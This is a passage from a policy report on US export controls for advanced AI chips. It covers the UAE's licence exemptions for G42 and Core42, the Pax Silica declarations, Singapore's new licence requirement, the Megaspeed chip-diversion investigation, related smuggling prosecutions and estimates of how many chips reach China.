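Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects some press reports that the rule made chips, satellites and military goods licence-free for the whole country. A company can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The criteria are American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance.

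BIS set no limit on the number of chips, but G42 and Core42 will lose their place on 6 April 2027 unless they have become "U.S. companies" or BIS has approved a new application. The rule does not define "U.S. companies". In September, G42 was in early talks about taking on an American majority shareholder or setting up a new entity in the United States but had made no final decision, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

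These two options would give Washington very different amounts of control. An American majority owner could replace G42's managers and would answer to American courts. A new company registered in Delaware might leave Sheikh Tahnoun in charge, in which case G42 would pass a headquarters test with little change in who runs the machines.

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent exemption, so Humain still depends on licences. The UAE's military help may partly explain the difference. BIS credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the chip access as a reward for that support. Such support shows that a government is a useful ally, but it is poor evidence that the country's data centres screen their customers well.

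### Does American operation keep China out?

Supporters of the agreements argue that the Gulf states will build large data centres with or without American help. They say that if American companies supply and run them, local engineers will learn American systems, and Washington can keep the owners compliant by threatening to withhold the next shipment. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also argued in 2025 that smuggling was a manageable risk because the server racks weighed about two tons and inspectors could count them.

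G42's conduct supports much of this argument. It gave up Chinese suppliers and investments to obtain American technology, and it is now considering giving up majority ownership. According to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Core42 chief executive Talal Al Kaissi said the July rule would strengthen AI security. Al Kaissi has an obvious interest in saying so, but G42 has much more to lose from a violation than a small reseller would. The UAE has also signed Pax Silica.

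The agreements have done less to keep China out of the wider Gulf market. Alibaba runs data centres in Dubai, and Huawei has a cloud region in Riyadh. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, announced in 2025 that it was using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its data centre. Aramco also holds 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies. A promise to avoid Chinese hardware does not exclude Chinese AI, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on American chips.

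Chinese customers are a more direct concern. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear Emirati companies could rent the new computing power to Beijing. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, BIS still requires a licence to ship chips to a Chinese-owned company in the UAE. Under the July rule, the recipient and every end user must also be on the approved list. But American export rules define an end user as someone who receives the item, so a customer who rents chips over a network is not an end user. In July, keeping Chinese renters out therefore depended mainly on the operators' customer checks and terms the governments had not published. BIS addressed rented chips separately in November.

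Having an American company run a data centre helps most in this respect when that company decides who gets an account, as Microsoft does in its own UAE data centres. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI is the user. OpenAI can control what happens on the machines it uses, but if it left, the chips would stay with G42.

### Surveillance, secrecy and private interests

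Some critics worry more about the Gulf governments than about China. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a messaging app with corporate links to G42, a spying tool for the Emirati government. The app's makers denied it. An Emirati security agency can now import advanced chips without a licence, and the July rule, unlike the Diffusion Rule's terms for validated users, has no terms on censorship or surveillance. Microsoft's terms with G42 may be stricter, but they don't bind the government, which BIS lists separately.

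Another objection is that the United States is helping to concentrate valuable infrastructure in a vulnerable place. The Diffusion Rule would have barred an American company with universal validation from placing more than 7% of its AI computing power in the UAE, whereas the July rule has no such limit. The UAE has promised to finance equal capacity in the United States, which partly answers the objection because American capacity would grow too, but this would not protect the machines in the Gulf.

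In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The Straits Times reported in September that officials were planning to spread the later phases of the campus across the country and were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy but give inspectors more sites to visit.

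All these risks are harder to judge because the terms are secret. The public knows that G42 and Humain have security and reporting duties, but not how often they must report, whether American officials can enter the buildings, or what counts as a violation. Governments have good reasons to keep the layout of a data centre secret, but those reasons do not apply to the share of chips that American companies get or the penalties for a breach.

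Secrecy matters more because of the business ties between the two leaderships. In 2025 MGX, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid in a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family partly owns. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors backed by the sheikh had also agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty. The White House denied any conflict of interest. This does not prove that the payments influenced chip policy, and the UAE's military help could also explain the July rule. But in that rule BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, and outsiders cannot check why without published criteria.

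### If the terms were broken

Suppose American officials discovered in 2027 that G42 had let a Chinese laboratory train a model in Abu Dhabi. BIS could remove G42 from the approved list at once or, if the April deadline had not passed, let its approval lapse. Under the Federal Register text, approval does not override BIS's rules against particular end uses and end users, so BIS could also place G42 on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign organisations. That would cut off spare parts and many software updates as well.

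None of these measures would bring back the delivered chips. The chips would still be subject to American re-export rules, but American officials have no power to enter a building in Abu Dhabi and remove them without Emirati consent. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 35,000 GB300s could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days, while cutting off new supplies would take years to have much effect.

American companies could act faster. OpenAI could stop offering its models from the site, and Microsoft could close accounts in its own data centres within hours. This would hurt Emirati customers who rely on hosted models, but it would not stop G42 from running a downloaded model on its own chips. A company such as Oracle might also hesitate to abandon a project worth billions of dollars.

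Washington would also have to weigh what the UAE could do in return. The UAE hosts American forces and has promised to finance American data centres, which gives it some protection against a harsh American response. The threat of losing future chips is therefore most credible when the UAE still expects many more and the United States could manage without Emirati money. Hancock quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who expected NVIDIA to honour its Gulf contracts after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, but probably to pay more attention to checks on how buyers use the chips.

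## The Pax Silica declarations and what signing them gives

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that have promised to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from mines and power plants to chips and data centres. The UAE joined in January 2026, and six months later BIS stopped requiring licences for its main chip buyers. Singapore had joined a month before the UAE, but BIS imposed a new licence requirement on it in November 2026. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while BIS decides on chip licences.

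### Members and observers

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. These seven appear in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, and in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the UAE as signatories, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven. The higher figures probably include governments that attended the launch or joined soon afterwards.

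Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India followed in February. In June, the State Department named ten new signatories in the week of the group's second summit, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The EU signed that same week, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. By early December there were 27 (26 countries and the EU), with Canada, Estonia and Taiwan as observers.

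Other totals exist. Bean counts Taiwan as a member in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. A figure of 35 refers to a separate statement from the June summit, in which governments favoured growth over strict regulation of AI. Some of those governments have not signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

The declaration sets no test for joining and creates no body to apply one. Its signatories include Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, but also Kazakhstan and Paraguay. In September Lithuania's foreign minister said the country planned to join and wanted to be "a trusted US partner", according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). Lithuania was not yet on the list of signatories in early December.

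### What the signatories promise

The declaration fits on two pages. The signatories write that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to every layer of AI technology, from minerals and chips to finished models. They don't define a trusted partner or state that every signatory is one. They promise only to try, so a country that failed to get chips could not show that they had broken a commitment.

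In return, the signatories agree to coordinate how they enforce their "respective policies" for keeping sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern". Each government therefore keeps its own export laws. The signatories also seek to build only data centres and networks that such countries do not control. The UAE has signed even though the Chinese company Alibaba runs data centres in Dubai, so members evidently do not treat this aim as a condition of entry.

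The Lithuanian government's website has a milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* than the December text. It refers to "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies, and to "cooperation" on enforcement rather than coordination. It omits both the phrase about countries or entities of concern and an opening tribute to President Trump's economic diplomacy. If some later members signed this version, members have not all made the same promises. The sentence on access for trusted partners is identical in both versions.

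Signing the declaration does not change any licence requirement. Neither version of it mentions licences, quotas or numbers of chips, and BIS can still restrict exports to any member. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements attached to it "yet", and described it as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule. That comparison is too favourable to Pax Silica, because an Indian company could at least calculate how many chips it might receive under the Diffusion Rule, whereas the declaration gives the company nothing to show an exporter or a licensing officer.

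A signature has more legal effect in Europe, where it can help a company join an AI Gigafactory consortium. The same company could still need an American licence for the chips.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members (the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE) signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes its purpose as fighting the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

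The ten governments proposed five working groups, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026):

- innovation policy
- adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The technology security group is the most likely to deal with diverted chips. It could, for example, agree on common warning signs for suspicious buyers or share the names of companies that have lied to exporters. The governments have not specified how any of the groups will do its work.

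The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories promised to protect sensitive technology, but Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign. Both already cooperate with American export controls in other ways, but a working group on chip security would have good reason to include them.

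Funding is uncertain too. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A Senate committee has since called for a State Department strategy covering Pax Silica, though such requests may not bind the department.

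### Pax Pass

At the June summit, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a planned fast lane for trusted shipments of AI goods, with a $50 million commitment. *US-India AI Partnership* (2026) reports that Pax Pass will combine cargo verification with AI risk assessment.

On 12 August the State Department invited bids for a cargo-verification platform that closely matches this plan, giving applicants eight days to respond. The work would begin in Panama, a Pax Silica member, and might expand to other countries.

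According to Bureaucracy Times' account of the funding documents, the platform would use cryptography to verify shipments, so that officials could detect altered records. Software would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and estimate each shipment's risk. Qualifying cargo would get faster processing, and inspectors could spend more time on the rest. Customs officers would still make their decisions under national law.

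The State Department named no preferred technical standard and left applicants to propose one. The documents also leave unclear who would control the data and how a company could correct a mistaken risk rating. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) adds that a private platform with overlapping functions was already operating in Panama. The public listing gave the total funding as $0, although the department had described a commitment of up to $50 million. In September the US embassy in Panama presented the project as a pilot still under evaluation, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winning bidder.

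No published description presents Pax Pass as a substitute for an export licence. If a distributor declared a crate of AI servers as ordinary computers but the manufacturer's record listed AI chips, the software could flag the mismatch before the crate left port. Comparing shipping papers would help much less if the papers were accurate and the buyer later rented the servers to a Chinese company.

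### Singapore's changing status

The Diffusion Rule put Singapore in its middle tier in January 2025, but this never limited Singapore's purchases. When Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration that December, most companies there that had no Chinese owners could already buy advanced chips without a licence.

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day, BIS announced its licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries. In a joint statement, Singapore's ministries pointed out the exemption for American-owned companies and said they were asking affected businesses about the likely impact, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

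In response, a government spokesperson said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). On 17 November Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access to American technology, which is close to what the Pax Silica Declaration had already promised to attempt.

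Sales figures overstate Singapore's use of chips. Tham reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's global chip revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. According to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in this trade and was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

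The signature and the licence requirement conflict less than their timing suggests. By signing, Singapore's government stated its intentions. BIS was judging the risk that companies there would divert chips, which can happen even under a well-meaning government. But signing did not earn Singapore enough trust to exempt ordinary buyers from the new requirement.

India was also in the middle tier in 2025 and has signed both declarations, but BIS did not add it to the November list. Taiwan was in the first tier and is only an observer, yet it also avoided the new requirement. Malaysia has signed neither declaration and received the same treatment as Singapore.

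| | Tier in January 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | New licence requirement in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Middle | Signed in December 2025 | Signed | Yes |
| India | Middle | Signed in February 2026 | Signed | No |
| Taiwan | First | Observer | Not signed | No |
| Malaysia | Middle | Not signed | Not signed | Yes |

The other three countries on BIS's list (Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand) have not signed either declaration. Four of the five are therefore outside Pax Silica. This is weak evidence that membership protects a country, because BIS left many non-members, such as Switzerland and Poland, off the list.

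American officials have reasons to court India that have little to do with chip security. The Carnegie Endowment describes concern in the United States about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology. It argues that American suppliers will also have to compete with products India develops itself. Inviting India to join Pax Silica requires little of Washington and may help keep Indian companies on American systems.

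Taiwan's chip factories make it indispensable to the supply chain, but the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a guest, alongside Canada, the EU and the OECD, a forum of mostly rich countries. The EU later became a full member. Taiwan has not, perhaps because most governments do not formally recognise it as a state.

### Common enforcement or symbolism

Bean defends Pax Silica but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are not members. Helberg presents the lack of structure as an advantage, calling Pax Silica "an action platform" and "Not another international bureaucracy", according to *US Unveils PaxPass for AI Goods at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

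Many governments resented the Diffusion Rule's public ranking, and few would accept the detailed conditions that Australia and Britain met for AUKUS. A loose declaration brings India, the Gulf states and Singapore into regular talks with the United States, Japan and South Korea. Their officials could start with modest tasks, such as exchanging customs data, and agree on stricter rules once they trust each other more. NE Global expected early work to include coordinating export controls and investment screening.

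So far, the enforcement record offers little support for this hope. Almost a year after Singapore signed the first declaration, Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it would act against companies that used Singapore to evade them. Singapore had let BIS inspect a data-centre company in June 2025, six months before Pax Silica existed, so its recent offer to help with American checks continues an earlier practice.

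Singapore has complaints too. According to Ng, its home affairs ministry has said that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help Singapore's own investigations into server sales, despite repeated requests. If the two governments cannot reliably exchange evidence on a case that matters to both, a declaration about coordination will not be enough.

Membership therefore remains mostly symbolic for access to chips. Under AUKUS, by contrast, Australia tightened its own export law and got a licence exemption in return. In a similar bargain within Pax Silica, Singapore might punish unauthorised re-exports of advanced chips under its own law, and BIS might drop the licence requirement for approved Singaporean buyers. The talks between Teo and Kessler could lead to such a bargain, but they are bilateral, so any other member would have to negotiate its own terms.

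### China's objection

Neither declaration names China, but Beijing sees itself as the target. When a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the Panama cargo project on 10 September 2026, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "exclusive groupings and geopolitical calculations are not conducive to technological development" in Latin America, the Caribbean and the rest of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). Guo called for open and inclusive development of AI.

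Chinese state media used sharper language after the San Francisco meeting. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security and called the result "a shackle on development". The newspaper argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of customers.

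The warning about costs is reasonable, because a company that must avoid the cheapest supplier of minerals or components will usually pay more, and its government may have to subsidise a replacement. Members of Pax Silica accept some of that cost as insurance against China cutting off supplies during a dispute. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need.

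A declaration without trade restrictions is harder to call a blockade. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, in Science and Technology Daily, quoted the Elcano Royal Institute's description of the original declaration as "still without an implementation mechanism". It also cited a news report that American export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow and had weakened NVIDIA in China. BIS imposed those controls under American law and would not need any Pax Silica signatures to keep them.

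## Megaspeed and other cases of chips resold or diverted

BIS agents inspected Megaspeed International, a data-centre company, in Singapore in June 2025. American investigators suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no prosecutor had announced charges against it by early December 2026.

### A Singaporean company with Chinese origins

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Chinese video game developer. According to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026), the company took its current name in March 2023, when a British Virgin Islands company called Huang Le Limited acquired all its shares. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. By November 2023 she was no longer a listed director, and an entity owned by Singaporean businessman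 Tan Yong Pong held the shares.

BIS introduced its headquarters test for advanced chips in the same month as the share sale. Under that test, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licences if it had a Chinese parent. The timing gives investigators a reason to examine the sale, but it doesn't show why the owners sold.

There are also reasons to doubt that Tan ran the company. Singapore's government has identified Alice Huang as Megaspeed's former chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers, and suspects her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, but in May 2026 Culper Research, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying she was "actually still our boss". Culper can profit from such claims, so the government's account deserves more weight. The Straits Times found no sign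 of activity at Megaspeed's office, and a relative of Tan's told the newspaper that he was believed to be based in China.

Even proof that she controlled Megaspeed might not settle how US law should classify it, because a Chinese citizen can own a company that is run from Singapore. Investigators would probably need to show that its managers worked from China or that a Chinese company controlled it.

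### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online. The imports came to about 136,000 units, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. If the Blackwell chips were all B200s, they alone would amount to more than 2.4 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule would have allotted a whole middle-tier country a third of that over three years.

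Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed became NVIDIA's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, though much of its hardware came through other companies. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, says Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion of chips, mostly from the American subsidiary of Inspur. Inspur is a Chinese server maker under US sanctions for aiding China's armed forces.

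NVIDIA needs no export licence to sell chips to a company inside the United States, even if the buyer's parent is on a US blacklist, because the sale is not an export. The buyer must follow the export rules itself when it ships servers abroad. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, said in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that Megaspeed had raised "many red flags", including its ownership claims and its possible ties to sanctioned companies.

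### Where the chips were

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Such rentals were not clearly unlawful before the November 2026 rule, so having Chinese customers did not prove that Megaspeed had committed an offence.

The stronger evidence is that Megaspeed's imports did not appear to match the chips running in its known data centres, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting. Some of the remaining chips may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or in buildings that the reporters did not know about.

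American investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China without licences, and whether it was in practice a Chinese company, which would have needed licences even for chips that never left Malaysia. A full count of the chips could disprove the smuggling allegation without settling who owned Megaspeed.

### The American and Singaporean investigations

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed the next month and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

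The joint statement says NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that he ordered the block in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. He also indicated that NVIDIA may not have told the server makers that distribute its chips in Southeast Asia about the block. If they did not know about it, the block would have done little to stop indirect sales.

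BIS could have bound every supplier by adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, but had not done so by 10 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, 2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

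Singapore's police and customs officers began their own investigation in February 2025, without a request from another country. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang*, says the officers suspected false declarations about server purchases. They questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport, but did not find enough evidence that she had committed a crime. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the authorities blamed this partly on how little information they had received. Megaspeed and six people other than Huang remain under investigation.

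### What Congress asked

On 5 November 2026 three Republican committee chairmen published a letter asking NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's protection against espionage and his interactions with Alice Huang, whom they called a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded that Alice Huang was a spy. Beijing rejected the allegation.

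The chairmen soon asked to question Teter and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, as well. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee also asked NVIDIA and the Commerce Department for briefings, in letters published in *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*. The letter to NVIDIA raised questions about its compliance with export law.

Democrats focused on how officials had handled the case. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) describes their 19 November letter to Lutnick about NVIDIA's influence on the investigation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Democrats asked for records by 1 December showing whether NVIDIA had contacted investigators and whether officials had halted or transferred the inquiry.

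Teter answered part of this the next day. He said that in 2025 he had spoken to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. Those officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. Their reply suggests his approach failed, at least with the staff. It doesn't explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for more than a year afterwards.

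NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned on 12 November, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). NVIDIA's compliance staff therefore again report to the chief executive who was in charge during the sales.

| Claim about Megaspeed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Chinese games company created it, and its shares changed hands twice in 2023 | Established by company records |
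| It imported about 136,000 NVIDIA chips | Reported from customs data |
| Alice Huang was one of its key controllers | Stated by Singapore's government; company records name Tan as owner from November 2023 |
| It sent chips to China without licences | Alleged; Megaspeed denies breaking the law; no charges |
| It made false declarations about servers | Under investigation in Singapore; no charges |
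| NVIDIA's lawyer contacted BIS about the case | Established by his own testimony |
| NVIDIA's contacts influenced the investigation | Under examination by House Democrats; the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book" |

### Cases that reached the courts

The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration, involving "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors".

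Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of NVIDIA H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 per chip, that would be roughly 4,700 chips. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

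In a much larger case, whose central claims are still unproven, federal prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of them went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. If the allegations are true, the network moved more than three times as much in those weeks as Hsu handled in eight months.

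Most smuggling cases are smaller. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over the export of 400 NVIDIA A100s to China and two more shipments that authorities stopped. The 400 chips have about the same peak 16-bit speed as 126 H100s.

Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip about servers bound for Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025). Police charged three men with fraud in February 2025, and prosecutors later put the transactions at about $390 million. By July 2026 the case had grown to four people and four companies. The Singapore Police Force (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, three of the accused falsely told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that a company in the Aperia Group, a Singaporean business, would be the end user of the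 servers. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

The trial may never reveal where the servers ended up, because the buyers are alleged to have lied to their suppliers, and a court could convict them of that without proof that any chip reached China. When K Shanmugam, the minister responsible, discussed the case in March 2025, officials knew only that the servers had gone to Malaysia. He said that whether they had gone further was something "we do not know for certain at this point" (Fortune, 2025).

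### How many chips reach China

Court cases give a rough minimum for total diversion. Some charges remain unproven, some cover attempted exports, and prosecutors can count only the shipments they know about.

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had no direct count, so they relied on press reports and other indirect evidence and used wide ranges for what they could not observe.

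The weakest assumption in any such estimate is the share of smuggling that becomes public. The calculation is simple:

total smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

Suppose, for illustration, that the known cases in one year involve 14,000 chips. The total number smuggled would be 42,000 if the known cases are a third of all smuggling, 140,000 if they are a tenth, and 420,000 if they are a thirtieth. Nobody has a good way to measure this share, because successful smugglers leave few records.

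The later Megaspeed reporting used a different method, subtracting the chips in known data centres from those in customs records. Imports are easier to count than secret sales, so the method gives a firm upper limit. If the customs count is complete, Megaspeed could not have diverted more than the roughly 136,000 chips it imported. The method's weakest assumption is that reporters found all of Megaspeed's data centres. The lower limit is zero because the unaccounted-for chips could all be in data centres they missed. Applying the method to a whole region would require a reliable list of the data centres there.

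### Smuggled, licensed and Chinese-made chips

Diverted chips matter more if China has few others. In 2024 Chinese companies could still lawfully buy the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with American limits, and analysts estimated that they bought about a million. The table compares the CNAS estimate of smuggled chips with these purchases and with Kessler's figure for Huawei's 2025 output, assuming that all the smuggled chips were H100s and that Huawei made only the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip at the time.

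| Source of chips | Number | Total TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024, low estimate | 10,000 | 0.16 billion | 10,000 |
| Smuggled in 2024, median estimate | 140,000 | 2.2 billion | 140,000 |
| H20s bought lawfully in 2024 | about 1 million | 2.4 billion | about 150,000 |
| Huawei's maximum output in 2025 | 200,000 | about 2.5 billion | about 160,000 |

Smugglers supplied almost as much computing power in 2024 as a million lawful H20s on the median estimate, but less than a tenth as much on the low estimate. The table somewhat overstates the smuggled computing power, because some of the smuggled chips were older and slower than the H100. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, so TPP understates how useful the lawful chips were for running models.

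Lawful supply may have grown much larger since then. After BIS eased its policy in January 2026, EconoTimes reported that US records showed approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. That is six times the CNAS median, though the approved chips may not have arrived.

Large lawful sales of H200s would reduce demand for smuggled ones, but not for newer chips that Chinese companies cannot buy openly. Over half of Megaspeed's reported imports were newer Blackwell chips.

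### One officer for Southeast Asia

BIS posts export control officers abroad to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer still has the goods and uses them as promised. In 2025 it had only one officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, and about a dozen worldwide. BIS completed more than 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, covering every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

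Megaspeed's reported imports would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. An officer who checked 100 servers every working day would need about eight months to check them all, without visiting any other company. Officers instead inspect a sample, which can reveal a large shortage but may miss a small one. They can also bring in agents from the United States for an important case. But a count shows only what was there on the day of the visit, and a company could move its servers the following week.

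These numbers help explain why the cases so often depend on tips and company records, and why Congress is interested in having chips report their own location.

### What the sellers know

NVIDIA often sells its chips to a server maker that is several steps removed from the company that will use them. NVIDIA is paid early in this chain and has no automatic right to enter the buildings where the chips end up. If it asks further questions about a customer, it may lose a sale, and it may learn facts that require it to stop selling.

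American law is meant to correct this incentive. BIS tells exporters not to ignore warning signs or avoid learning unwelcome facts about a customer, and a company can face penalties if it had reason to know of a violation. But a criminal case generally requires proof that someone broke the rules knowingly, which is hard to show when each company in the chain has a signed statement from the next.

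How much a seller must notice is partly a matter of judgement. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. For a customer of Megaspeed's size, 50 chips would be less than 0.04% of the total, and a clerical error could easily account for them. But eight data centres each missing 50 chips would together be missing 400, the same number as in the Florida case.

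BIS also relies on NVIDIA for more than compliance. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions for H200 sales to China in early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies, and presented their position on a call with American officials. Consulting buyers can reveal conditions that nobody could meet, but here the buyers' views reached officials through a company that would profit from weaker conditions. When asked about reports that two proposed intermediaries might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether diversion within China mattered.

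Server makers and distributors know more than NVIDIA about the customer, though less about the chips. In the Singapore case, prosecutors allege a fraud against Dell, Super Micro and Asus in which each received false statements about the end user. A supplier can check a company's registration and visit its office before shipping, but after delivery it usually needs the customer's permission to look inside the data centre. A small distributor may also depend on one large buyer, and has little reason to offend it with questions that competitors do not ask.

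### What transit countries can do

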